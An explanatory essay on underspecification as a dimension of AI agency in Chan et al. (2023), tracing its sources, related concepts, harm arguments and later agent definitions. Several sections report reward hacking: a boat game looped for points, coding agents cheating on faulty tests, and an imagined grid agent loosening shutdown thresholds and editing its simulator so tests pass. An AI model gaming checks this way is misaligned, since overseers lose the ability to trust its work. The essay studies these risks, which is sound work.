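# Underspecification as a dimension of AI agency in Chan et al. (2023)

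## What Chan et al. mean by underspecification

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) use underspecification as one of four characteristics to judge how much of an agent an AI system is. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how. A program that can produce a market report from a one-line request has a lot of it, while one that needs every step written down has almost none.

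Chan and 21 coauthors posted the paper online in February 2023 and presented it that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers in that field had documented the harms of algorithms in areas such as policing, finance and health care. Chan and colleagues wanted them also to anticipate what might go wrong with systems that act with less and less human direction, before those systems became widespread.

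Disciplines have long disagreed about what counts as an agent. Chan et al. treat agency as a matter of degree and ask which features of a system tend to increase it, without trying to settle the dispute. Someone worried about harm mainly needs to compare the next system with the current one, and a yes-or-no definition would turn every comparison into an argument about where to draw the line. Ranking one system as more agentic than another implies nothing about consciousness, and in their view it doesn't reduce the responsibility of the people who build and run it. Russell and Norvig are similarly relaxed about the word in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

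The four characteristics are these:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide, without a concrete specification of how to accomplish it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
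- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

Chan et al. do not assign weights to the characteristics they list. They claim only that these characteristics tend to increase agency, particularly in combination, so a system can score high on one of them and still be a poor example of an agent.

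### The definition at work

Chan and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a literature review. A researcher using a search engine thinks up the queries, judges which results to read, follows the citations, notices that two groups of authors use one word differently, and decides when to stop. The engine only ranks pages for each query. Now suppose a system needs only the topic to produce the finished review. The goal is the same, but the system works out the steps instead of the researcher.

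Many systems would fall between these two. One might need a list of databases and some rules about what to include, while another might work alone until it reached a choice it had to ask about. A system's underspecification also depends on the goal. For the small goal of ranking a billion pages against a query, the search engine needs no guidance from its user, who probably doesn't know how to rank pages, but its designers wrote much of the method into it. The definition covers guidance from both operators and designers, so a procedure built in by designers lowers a system's underspecification just as one typed in by the user does. Later authors have kept the core of this idea but changed the wording. For example, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes dynamically generated courses of action in its definition of agency.

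### Where the idea comes from

Chan and colleagues name two sources. One is principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about people who get others to do things for them. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If an owner dictated a manager's every move, the manager would not be an agent in this sense.

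*Agency Theory*, Eisenhardt's (1989) review of that literature, comes closer still to underspecification. She calls a task programmable to the extent that the principal can specify in advance what the agent should do. A shop cashier's job is much more programmable than a technology entrepreneur's. An employer can pay a cashier for behaviour, by the hour, because it is easy to check whether the cashier is doing the right things. Investors tend to reward an entrepreneur for results, with shares, under a contract that states the goal and leaves the means open.

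This idea changes in two ways when applied to AI. First, underspecification is a property of the system doing the task, whereas programmability is a property of the task itself. Running a start-up is hard to script in advance whoever does it, but Chan and colleagues ask whether a given system could do it without a script. Second, the economists' problem arises from a conflict of interest. Eisenhardt notes that if principal and agent want the same thing, the agent behaves as the principal would like whether or not anyone is watching. The definition of underspecification includes no such conflict, so a perfectly loyal system that finds its own way to the goal has just as much underspecification as a disloyal one.

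The other source is Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy, which holds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer already knew rather than on what it perceives. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle can't revise it. An autonomous agent would learn, so it could make up for what its designer got wrong or left out.

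These two sources describe slightly different properties. The economists focus on what the principal leaves the agent to decide, while Russell and Norvig focus on where the knowledge behind the decision came from. The two usually go together, but a chess engine, discussed below, can have one without the other.

### An ability, or a gap in a request

Chan et al. define underspecification as an ability of a system, whereas in ordinary English the word describes a request that leaves something out. This difference has caused a fair amount of confusion, because a system's ability and how much a request leaves out vary independently.

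A capable system that follows very detailed instructions line by line keeps its ability to work without them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal-agent analysis of agents built on large language models, includes procedural instructions and possible ways to overcome obstacles among the things a principal may put into a task specification. Likewise, typing a vague request such as "sort out my finances" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't make the spreadsheet any more of an agent.

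So the system has to reach the goal without being told how. Chan et al. slightly blur the distinction between a system's ability and its circumstances. When they review systems that learned to play Go, Diplomacy and Minecraft, they stress that the designers did not specify how to complete the tasks, which is a fact about how people built the systems rather than what the systems can do. That fact is evidence of agency only because the systems then played well.

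### Three neighbouring ideas

Chan and colleagues take the term from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who use it differently in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. That paper is about the training pipeline, which includes the data, the type of model, the training procedure and the final test. It calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the model didn't train on. This is a problem when those models behave differently in real use. The good ones can't be identified from their test scores, so which model the pipeline returns depends on some arbitrary detail, such as the random seed.

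Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard textbook model, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious govern the spread. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of

β − 1/D.

Early case counts can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But at the predicted peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first case, and about 1.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to one set of data, starting from different guesses for D, and got a wide spread of forecasts.

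D'Amour and colleagues call the solution to a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions work equally well, and a goal with open means fits that description. But in an underspecified pipeline the solutions are trained models, and accidents of training determine which one results, often without anyone noticing. In Chan and colleagues' sense the solutions are courses of action, and the system chooses among them while it works. The epidemic model comes from an underspecified pipeline but has hardly any agency, since it turns some numbers into other numbers by a fixed rule. A hand-written route planner has no training pipeline, but it still finds its own route.

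Much recent work on AI agents uses "underspecified" in a second related sense, to describe incomplete instructions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, call an instruction underspecified when it omits the correct operation, the object to operate on or the scope. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents around their users, gives the example "optimize the code", which doesn't indicate which aspect of the code should improve. Such instructions leave out information about what the user wants, whereas an instruction that only leaves open how to achieve a goal does not.

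A run can be fully specified in the sense used by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) and still leave plenty of room for underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense. *AM-Bench* defines a fully specified task as one that states the goal (the intended final state and the deliverables), the context (such as inputs and environment) and the constraints (such as permitted actions and things to preserve). The definition doesn't include a general procedure for doing the task. Some of the tasks do prescribe particular steps, such as one on directory permissions that requires certain configuration and validation actions, but otherwise an agent given the complete version still has to work out how to reach the goal.

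Other definitions don't clearly separate unspecified methods from unclear goals. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a query underspecified when it and its context together can't uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, that would cover nearly every delegated task, because a user who doesn't care how the work gets done has no single sequence in mind. Their example suggests a narrower meaning. A user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets, when the user might have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it. The instruction didn't make clear what result the user wanted, so it was also unclear what the agent had permission to do.

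The third related concept is the wrong objective. Russell and Norvig imagine scoring a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can get an excellent score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back on it and cleaning again. The instruction is complete and precise, but it isn't what the owner wants. They recommend measuring the state one wants, a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the robot should behave. This corrects the goal while leaving the robot free to choose how to reach it. Prescribing a fixed cleaning route would also stop the dumping, but the robot couldn't adapt when someone moved the sofa.

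It is harder to distinguish an incomplete instruction from a wrong objective. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) discuss a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, yet the parties surely don't mean it to bind if a hurricane destroys the crop. The missing exception could be called a gap in the contract or an error in it, and the choice makes little difference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such flaws routine and largely unavoidable in the rewards that AI designers write. Under either description, the flaw is in what the principal asked for. Underspecification is the degree to which an agent can achieve a goal without being told how, so it can be high even when the goal is exactly right.

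### Hard cases

Chan and colleagues call a scripted factory robot autonomous but say it lacks agency. It is autonomous in the everyday sense that it runs for hours with nobody at the controls. Russell and Norvig would not call it autonomous, because it relies entirely on its designer's knowledge. Which of the four characteristics best explains the robot's lack of agency?

Of the four dimensions of agency in Chan et al. (2023), underspecification best explains why a scripted welding arm doesn't seem to be much of an agent. Directness of impact doesn't explain it, because the arm changes the metal with no human in between and so scores near the top. Goal-directedness is a weak explanation, because the arm does act as if someone had built it to hit a countable target, such as good welds per hour. Long-term planning is a somewhat better one, because the arm makes no plans. But each weld may well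 depend on the last, and what disqualifies the arm is that an engineer made those decisions beforehand, which is already a point about who supplied the method. Because that method is fixed, the arm welds empty space if the car door is moved ten centimetres. An arm that could look at the misplaced door and work out a new path would seem more of an agent, even if its goal and planning horizon stayed the same.

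A chess engine is harder to classify. Its goal is fixed and the rules forbid most conceivable moves, but they don't specify how to win. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) mentions that Go, the board game that the program AlphaGo mastered, has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. Chess also has far more variations than anyone could script, so the engine has to choose its own moves in positions that no one has seen before. Its underspecification is therefore high for the goal of winning at chess.

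How underspecified a game engine's task is depends on what counts as specifying how to do it. Older engines searched ahead with an algorithm written by programmers and judged positions by rules that programmers and strong players had tuned by hand. AlphaZero, a later system from the makers of AlphaGo, started with the rules of the game and learned the rest by playing itself. An economist would see little difference, because in both cases the principal leaves the choice of moves to the machine. The two differ sharply under Russell and Norvig's test, and Chan and colleagues seem to lean towards that view. They describe modern designers as supplying high-level learning algorithms that are not specific to a task, and don't treat this as telling the system how to do the task. On this reading, the hand-tuned engine falls somewhere in the middle.

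The definition also lets us compare systems only on a given goal, with no way to add up across goals. The chess engine can reach one goal unaided and no others, while a household robot might manage a hundred goals, each with a little help. We can't tell from the definition which of the two has more underspecification.

A present-day coding agent is another example. Ji and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which a language model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, and the harness, the software around the model, runs it and returns the result. The loop repeats until the turn is complete. If a programmer tells the agent to "fix the failing tests", it has to find out which tests fail, read the code, guess the cause, change something and run the tests again. An agent that succeeds without being given a procedure shows a good deal of underspecification.

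The instruction is also incomplete. The programmer presumably wants the program repaired, but "fix the tests" could also mean updating outdated tests, and nothing forbids deleting them. The agent may also have the wrong objective, if its training rewarded it whenever the tests passed, regardless of how. All three problems can occur with the same four-word instruction, which helps explain why people confuse them.

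Rewriting the request separates gaps in the instruction from freedom over the means. "Make the date-parsing test pass by correcting the program, leave every test file alone, and don't break anything that works now" closes the obvious gaps, but the agent still has to find the bug and devise the repair, so the means are nearly as open as before. "On line 42, change the less-than sign to less-than-or-equal" leaves almost no choice of means, and any typist could carry it out. The agent's ability is the same for all three requests, and only how much of it the programmer calls on varies.

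The coding agent also shows where underspecification overlaps with the other characteristics. If a task takes many steps and nobody supplies them, the system must find a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones, which is roughly how Chan and colleagues define long-term planning. Underspecification and long-term planning are therefore hard to separate in long tasks, but a short task can be underspecified without requiring much planning. A program that draws a picture from a one-line description determines almost everything about the picture but needn't plan beyond it. Long predictions also don't require underspecification. A climate simulation predicts a century ahead, which meets the part of the planning definition about long predictions, but it follows equations that scientists wrote down for it.

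Underspecification overlaps with directness of impact because human supervision can reduce both. Chan and colleagues write that a less agentic system needs more human intervention, either to make decisions or to specify procedures. One person often does both. Still, a literature-review system that hands its report to a researcher chooses its own methods but has little direct impact, and the welding arm is the reverse. Coding agents can fall almost anywhere in between, because their users can choose to confirm every action, let low-risk edits through, or let the agent act without individual approvals. Confirming every action lowers directness by putting a human between the agent and the world, but the agent still chooses how to do the task unless the user rejects a proposal and says what to do instead. Users seldom reject proposals. Ji and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that users of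 its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts.

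## Why leaving the means open can lead to harm

Chan and colleagues attribute the harms they expect to rising agency as a whole, and they give no separate argument that underspecification is dangerous. The clearest consequence they draw from it comes in a passage about profit. A system that needs no instructions about method has a larger set of solutions to search, so it may find one that is more efficient than anything a person would have thought of. An argument about harm can start from the same fact:

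1. When nobody specifies the method, the system has more ways of reaching the goal to choose from.
2. Some of those ways break constraints that nobody stated.
3. The system chooses whichever plan best serves its objective, and the objective leaves those constraints out.
4. No human checks the choice before it takes effect.

If all of this holds, the system can do something harmful that nobody asked for and nobody would have approved. But underspecification only gives the system a wide choice of methods. Goal-directedness makes it choose among them by an objective, and without that it would have no particular tendency to pick the bad plans. Directness of impact lets it act without a check. If a system only writes proposals, its worst plan does nothing until somebody carries it out. This fits the paper's emphasis on the characteristics in combination. Long-term planning isn't strictly necessary,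 but it multiplies the options. Ten choices at each of six steps make a million plans, and the person who set the goal will have thought of very few of them.

### An illustration with ten plans

In an invented example, an office manager asks a system to free up space on a full server. Ten plans would work, but three would delete records that the manager didn't think to say the company has to keep. A system that picks a plan at random causes harm 30 per cent of the time. A system that picks the fastest plan causes harm every time if that plan is one of the three, and never otherwise.

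Picking the fastest plan is riskier than picking one at random only if bad plans are more common near the top of the ranking. They often are, because respecting a constraint usually takes extra time or effort. Here, it takes time to find out whether anyone still needs a file, so plans that skip this step are faster. If speed had nothing to do with which files matter, the fastest plan would be bad about 30 per cent of the time across many tasks like this one, the same rate as for a plan picked at random.

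The manager could add a constraint, such as "keep everything the auditors might want". If this rules out all three bad plans and the system obeys it, the system takes the fastest of the remaining seven and little is lost. But if she remembers only two of the three, the random system still causes harm one time in eight. The system that picks the fastest plan may be no safer than before, since the bad plan she forgot may be the fastest of the eight.

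She could also dictate the procedure by telling the system to empty the temporary folder. This removes the risk that the system chooses a harmful plan, but adds the risk that the server doesn't look the way she expects. If a colleague moved the accounts into that folder last night, a system that follows the instruction to the letter deletes them, whereas one with some freedom might have checked the folder first.

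Or she could review the plan before the system runs it. The system would still choose the same plan, but she could reject it before it affects the server. It's often easier to recognise a bad plan than to think of it in advance. But recognising one is much harder when the plan has two hundred commands, and users of coding agents tend to approve nearly everything.

Another remedy is to change how the system chooses. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, point to quantilizers, which pick at random from some top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer that picked from the fastest five plans would cause harm 20 per cent of the time if one of those five were bad, and 60 per cent if all three bad plans were among them. Both rates are better than always taking the fastest plan when that plan is bad, but 60 per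 cent is worse than the 30 per cent that would result from picking at random from all ten.

### Why constraints go unstated

A more careful manager would have forgotten less, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write everything down. People can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through the ones they can foresee may take more effort than it's worth. Some of what they care about is also hard to describe or measure.

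Their main example is a robot that earns reward only for carrying boxes across a room. After its training, a vase appears in its path. Nothing in the reward concerns vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it. Her written contract doesn't cover vases either, but she knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract that the robot has no access to.

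All delegation leaves something open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or expect a court to settle the matter. These gaps are tolerable because a human agent can usually work out what belongs in them and has reasons to act accordingly. Leaving the means open is more dangerous with a system that can't work this out, or that can but doesn't take the answer into account.

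A current language model, trained on huge amounts of human writing, can presumably infer that people don't want their vases broken, which the box-carrying robot could not. The more important problem now is whether that inference affects what the model does when a plan that breaks the vase scores better. No simple rule could replace such judgement. "Disturb as little as possible" protects the vase, but it's the wrong rule if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and there's no time to go around.

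### What the theorems cover

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a simple model to examine how bad the outcome can get when a system optimises an objective that leaves something out. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually having more of one attribute means having less of another. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and maximises it.

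In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer of a recommendation system values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. When they plotted this kind of optimisation starting from high diversity and well-being, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

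Their main theorem gives conditions under which there is no limit to the loss: name any level of value, however low, and the robot eventually pushes the person below it. It has two main conditions:

- For every level of value, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This would fail if, say, a unit of extra revenue always made up for a unit of lost well-being and used the same resources. The robot could then go on trading one for the other without making the person worse off.
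- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being has a floor that people can live with, the loss stops there.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot optimises it all the way.

This theorem is about objectives that leave something out, not about open means. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box whose methods the human can't predict, so the means are always open and only the objective's completeness is in question. If the objective were complete, the theorem would give no reason to worry about open means. It bears on the argument above because one can rewrite an unstated constraint as an omitted attribute. For example, "don't break the vase" becomes a preference for intact vases that the objective leaves out. The theorem then supports the claim that a system choosing by its objective will override what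 the objective omits. It can't show that harm increases when a user gives fewer instructions about method.

They also show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute fixed, a gain on its objective is a gain for the person. Regularly updating the objective can also guarantee improvement if the person picks the attributes that matter most at the time, and the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react.

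Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a stand-in for one's real values does harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the theorem insightful but too narrow, since it covers only objectives that omit an attribute entirely. Cross and colleagues consider objectives that include every attribute but weigh them too crudely. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that such objectives exist whenever people would hate some efficient trade-off between the attributes, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one of these objectives.

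In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study something closer to open means, namely objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. For example, a designer might reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence, much as in the ten-plan example. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent takes two steps that random behaviour would never produce together. It loosens the thresholds that trigger the shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

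Their main result is a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must carry if a very capable agent is to be safe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ q).

V is the lowest expected value that counts as safe, and q is roughly the value that a very capable agent would deliver if it pursued an arbitrary objective. D measures, in bits, the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability q. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in a small file. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, because an outcome in their model is an entire future history. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of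 them, since most will turn out to be unattainable.

The basic version of the bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But human preferences carry over between similar outcomes, so someone who hates one blackout will hate the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes in known groups of equal value and argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The bound also applies to an objective fixed in advance, and they suggest that an agent that keeps learning what the designer wants might avoid the problem.

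### The benefit has the same source

Leaving the means open can lead to harm, but it is also much of the reason to build agentic systems. Chan and colleagues expect more agentic systems to be cheaper, because they need less human intervention, and often better at the task. Their example is move 37, an apparently confusing move that AlphaGo played in its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had told the program to play it, and a procedure written by experts might well have excluded it.

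AlphaGo's Move 37 was harmless because the rules of Go state all the constraints that matter, so any legal move that helps win is acceptable, however strange it looks. The argument for harm depends on some plans breaking unstated constraints, so it fails in Go even though the means are left open. In a hospital or a bank, a strange but effective plan might be a useful discovery or might break an unstated constraint, and its score on the objective wouldn't show which.

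Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective carrying only a little information can still produce better results than an uninformed agent would, as long as the agent optimises it gently enough. But they acknowledge that restricting how hard an agent optimises also limits what it can achieve.

### Reward hacking

The standard example of a system finding an unwanted route to a high score is from 2016, when OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points. The boat circled, hitting targets that gave points, and never finished the race. Chan and colleagues call this reward hacking and connect it with several elements of agency, particularly goal-directedness. That emphasis seems right. The boat needed freedom to steer both to circle for points and to race, and rewarding it for finishing would have corrected the objective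 without restricting that freedom.

Language models can fail in a similar way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a small text version of a boat race without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile to collect points instead of going round the course. To test whether the missing goal caused the failure, they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its score on a hidden measure of real progress rose from −9 to 22. A reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without being told the goal, so the incomplete instruction explained only part of the failure.

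In Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, coding agents cheated even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed, so the agents could pass only by cheating, but they could report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted. Even without an example to copy, a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

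These results suggest that stating a constraint may not be enough. Agents were much more likely to break the same rule when they had reason to think that passing the tests was what counted. Review also helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so capable agents don't necessarily cheat when the means are left open.

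Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't indicate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly treats two earlier studies of reward hacking as weak evidence of a real problem, and identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would hack rewards under natural conditions.

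### Slow harms and loss of control

In the server example, somebody would notice the missing records fairly soon. Chan and colleagues are also concerned with harms that are delayed or spread through society, where decisions that each look trivial add up to damage. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also discuss recommendation systems trained to increase engagement over long periods, which have an incentive to change what users want or believe, because a user with different tastes may be easier to keep engaged.

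A designer who asks a recommender system for more engagement, but leaves the means open, may never think to rule out changing people's tastes. Checking decisions one at a time wouldn't help much, since no single recommendation is objectionable. A reviewer would have to look at the whole sequence, which long-term planning makes harder to understand.

Chan and colleagues also argue that separate groups may each hand over a function to a capable system because it's cheaper or works better, without any of them considering the overall loss of human control large enough to worry about. If such a system set tax policy, for example, citizens would need to know why it chose that policy as well as what the policy was. People who specify a procedure know at least part of the reason for each step, but those who specify only a goal may have to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Chan and colleagues also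 expect power to concentrate among the developers and investors who control these systems. That could happen even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted, so it doesn't depend on unstated constraints.

### Whether talk of agency excuses developers

If a system chose the harmful plan by itself, its developers might claim that the harm wasn't their doing. Some critics therefore call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build the systems and profit from them. Chan and colleagues share this concern but still use the word "agency", partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people can be responsible for agents they don't fully control. The law already holds employers liable for negligent hiring, for example, when an employee causes harm. Chan and colleagues would also look beyond individual developers to the economic incentives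 and company cultures that push systems into use.

The comparison with employers works well for open means. An employer who delegates a job doesn't choose each of the worker's actions, but does choose whom to hire and how much to leave to them. Likewise, a company that deploys a system without specifying its methods has decided to leave them open. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what the company should have foreseen. Negligence usually depends on this, and a developer could say that nobody predicted the system's particular plan. But reward hacking is a well-known kind of failure, even when its exact form is a surprise. Developers also bear more of the burden than employers do, because a human worker who breaks the vase can pay for it or lose her job, while a robot has no money or reputation to protect.

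## How later definitions and surveys of AI agents use the idea

Most later definitions of AI agents include underspecification in some form, but few list it as a separate characteristic, probably because the definitions had to be usable on real products. It's fairly easy to check whether a person has to approve an agent's actions, but much harder to tell how well the agent would perform without instructions.

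### From an ability to a fact about instructions

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined agentic AI systems as those that can keep acting in ways that serve their goals over a long period "without their behavior having been specified in advance" (quoted in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). This is close to underspecification, but it leaves out guidance given during the task. If a user steers a coding agent by typing the next command after seeing each result, nobody specified the agent's behaviour in advance, but the user is still telling it how to do the task. Chan and colleagues would count that guidance as specification, because their definition doesn't depend on when the guidance arrives.

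*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), a sequel about oversight also led by Alan Chan, argues that governing agents requires information about who uses them, and where, why and how. It summarises the four characteristics in one sentence, in which an agent acts directly on the world in pursuit of distant goals "with little human intervention or specification of how to do so". In its list of the four, underspecification becomes "the degree to which the system's behaviour is specified".

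The 2024 wording reverses the scale, which is harmless, but it also leaves out the system's ability to work from loose instructions. Under this wording, a coding agent is less of an agent while it follows line-by-line instructions, whereas its underspecification in the 2023 sense stays the same. That may suit a paper about agents in use, since the same system can behave very differently with different tools and prompts. But a regulator would presumably also want to know what the agent could do if given looser instructions.

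*Visibility into AI Agents* is more helpful on what has the ability. It doesn't count a language model by itself as an agent. It describes AutoGPT, a harness that gives a model a high-level goal and has it repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. Somebody designed that routine, but it's the same whether the goal is to book a holiday or research a market, so it contains little instruction on how to do either. The degree of underspecification depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can increase it without a change to the model.

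### An entry test for a catalogue

*The AI Agent Index*, published in February 2025 by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, was the first public database of deployed agentic systems. They chose not to define "agent" and instead looked for systems that show some combination of Chan et al.'s four characteristics to a significant degree. Their description of underspecification is almost the same as the original, but refers to a "precise" specification instead of a "concrete" one.

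The researchers chose which systems to include using a decision graph, a flow chart of tests. A candidate had to be a complete system, which ruled out bare language models and most toolkits for building agents. It also had to be open source or in real use by the end of 2024, handle a diverse range of tasks, and have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, judged by the four characteristics. The last step let the researchers admit a system at their discretion, which they did only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. They included 67 systems, 50 of which specialised in software engineering or in operating computers.

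ChatGPT-4o could hold an open-ended conversation, search the web and combine what it found. A user who wanted an overview of a topic didn't have to suggest search terms or an outline, so ChatGPT-4o already had a fair amount of underspecification for such goals. It mostly lacked ways to act on the world and to carry out long plans. A system that met this standard therefore probably did so through its directness of impact or long-term planning. It's hard to be sure, because the index describes each system in 33 fields, such as its tools, developer and safety tests, but doesn't score the four characteristics.

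The requirement that an agent handle diverse tasks is not one of the four dimensions of agency in Chan et al. (2023). It excluded programs that only propose fixes for software problems, even though such a program may have to work out for itself how to reach a fix. The range of tasks a system could handle was therefore already one factor in whether it counted as an agent.

Casper and colleagues also write that agentic systems bring new risks that stem specifically from the four characteristics. In their example, a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. This illustrates directness of impact well, but it doesn't show that underspecification adds to the risk, because a system that followed somebody's hacking script line by line would cause the same harm just as directly.

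Most of the risks in *Visibility into AI Agents* likewise come from removing humans from the loop, which lets an agent take several consequential steps before anybody notices. But one risk fits underspecification better. The paper warns that agents could help untrained people do serious damage, for example with biological or chemical tools, and attributes this to the fact that no human in the loop would be required. An untrained person, though, lacks the method. A novice could stay in the loop by approving every step the agent proposed and still gain expertise he doesn't have. This harm depends on the system's ability to work out how to reach the goal, not on unstated constraints, because the agent does exactly what its user wants.

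### Underspecification under other names

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a different set of dimensions in April 2025. They compared seven definitions from computer science, including Shavit's but not Chan's, and arrived at autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so it roughly replaces directness of impact. Pieces of underspecification turn up in the other three:

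- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, which includes managing without step-by-step guidance.
- Goal complexity reaches its highest level when an agent can also generate its own goals and "interpret underspecified objectives".
- Generality is the range of tasks and settings an agent can handle, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link its higher levels to Shavit's phrase about behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

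Chan and colleagues deliberately avoided the word "autonomy", although underspecification seems to fit naturally under it. They thought autonomy corresponded mainly to directness of impact but overlapped with the other three characteristics, and so merged things they wanted to keep apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale has this problem. Level 0 is defined by who decides the method, since the system can act only as its principal dictates. The higher levels mostly concern how many tasks the system can do and how closely somebody has to watch it. A scripted welding arm would therefore be at the bottom if ranked by who decided its method, but higher if ranked by how long it can run unsupervised.

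Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They say it needs people to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and make sure it follows tournament rules. This help doesn't include instructions on how to win, so AlphaGo's underspecification for the goal of winning at Go is about as high as it could be, but its profile has no separate rating for underspecification.

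The phrase "underspecified objectives" causes a different confusion. An underspecified objective is an incomplete instruction, because the goal itself is unclear and needs interpreting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to handle one at level 5, above the level 4 they give to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and to Waymo's self-driving car. They presumably mean something demanding, since even early chatbots could make sense of "write something nice for my sister's birthday". But a reader who knew the word only from their paper might conclude that no existing system had any underspecification, although AlphaGo already had a lot of it in 2016 in Chan et al.'s sense.

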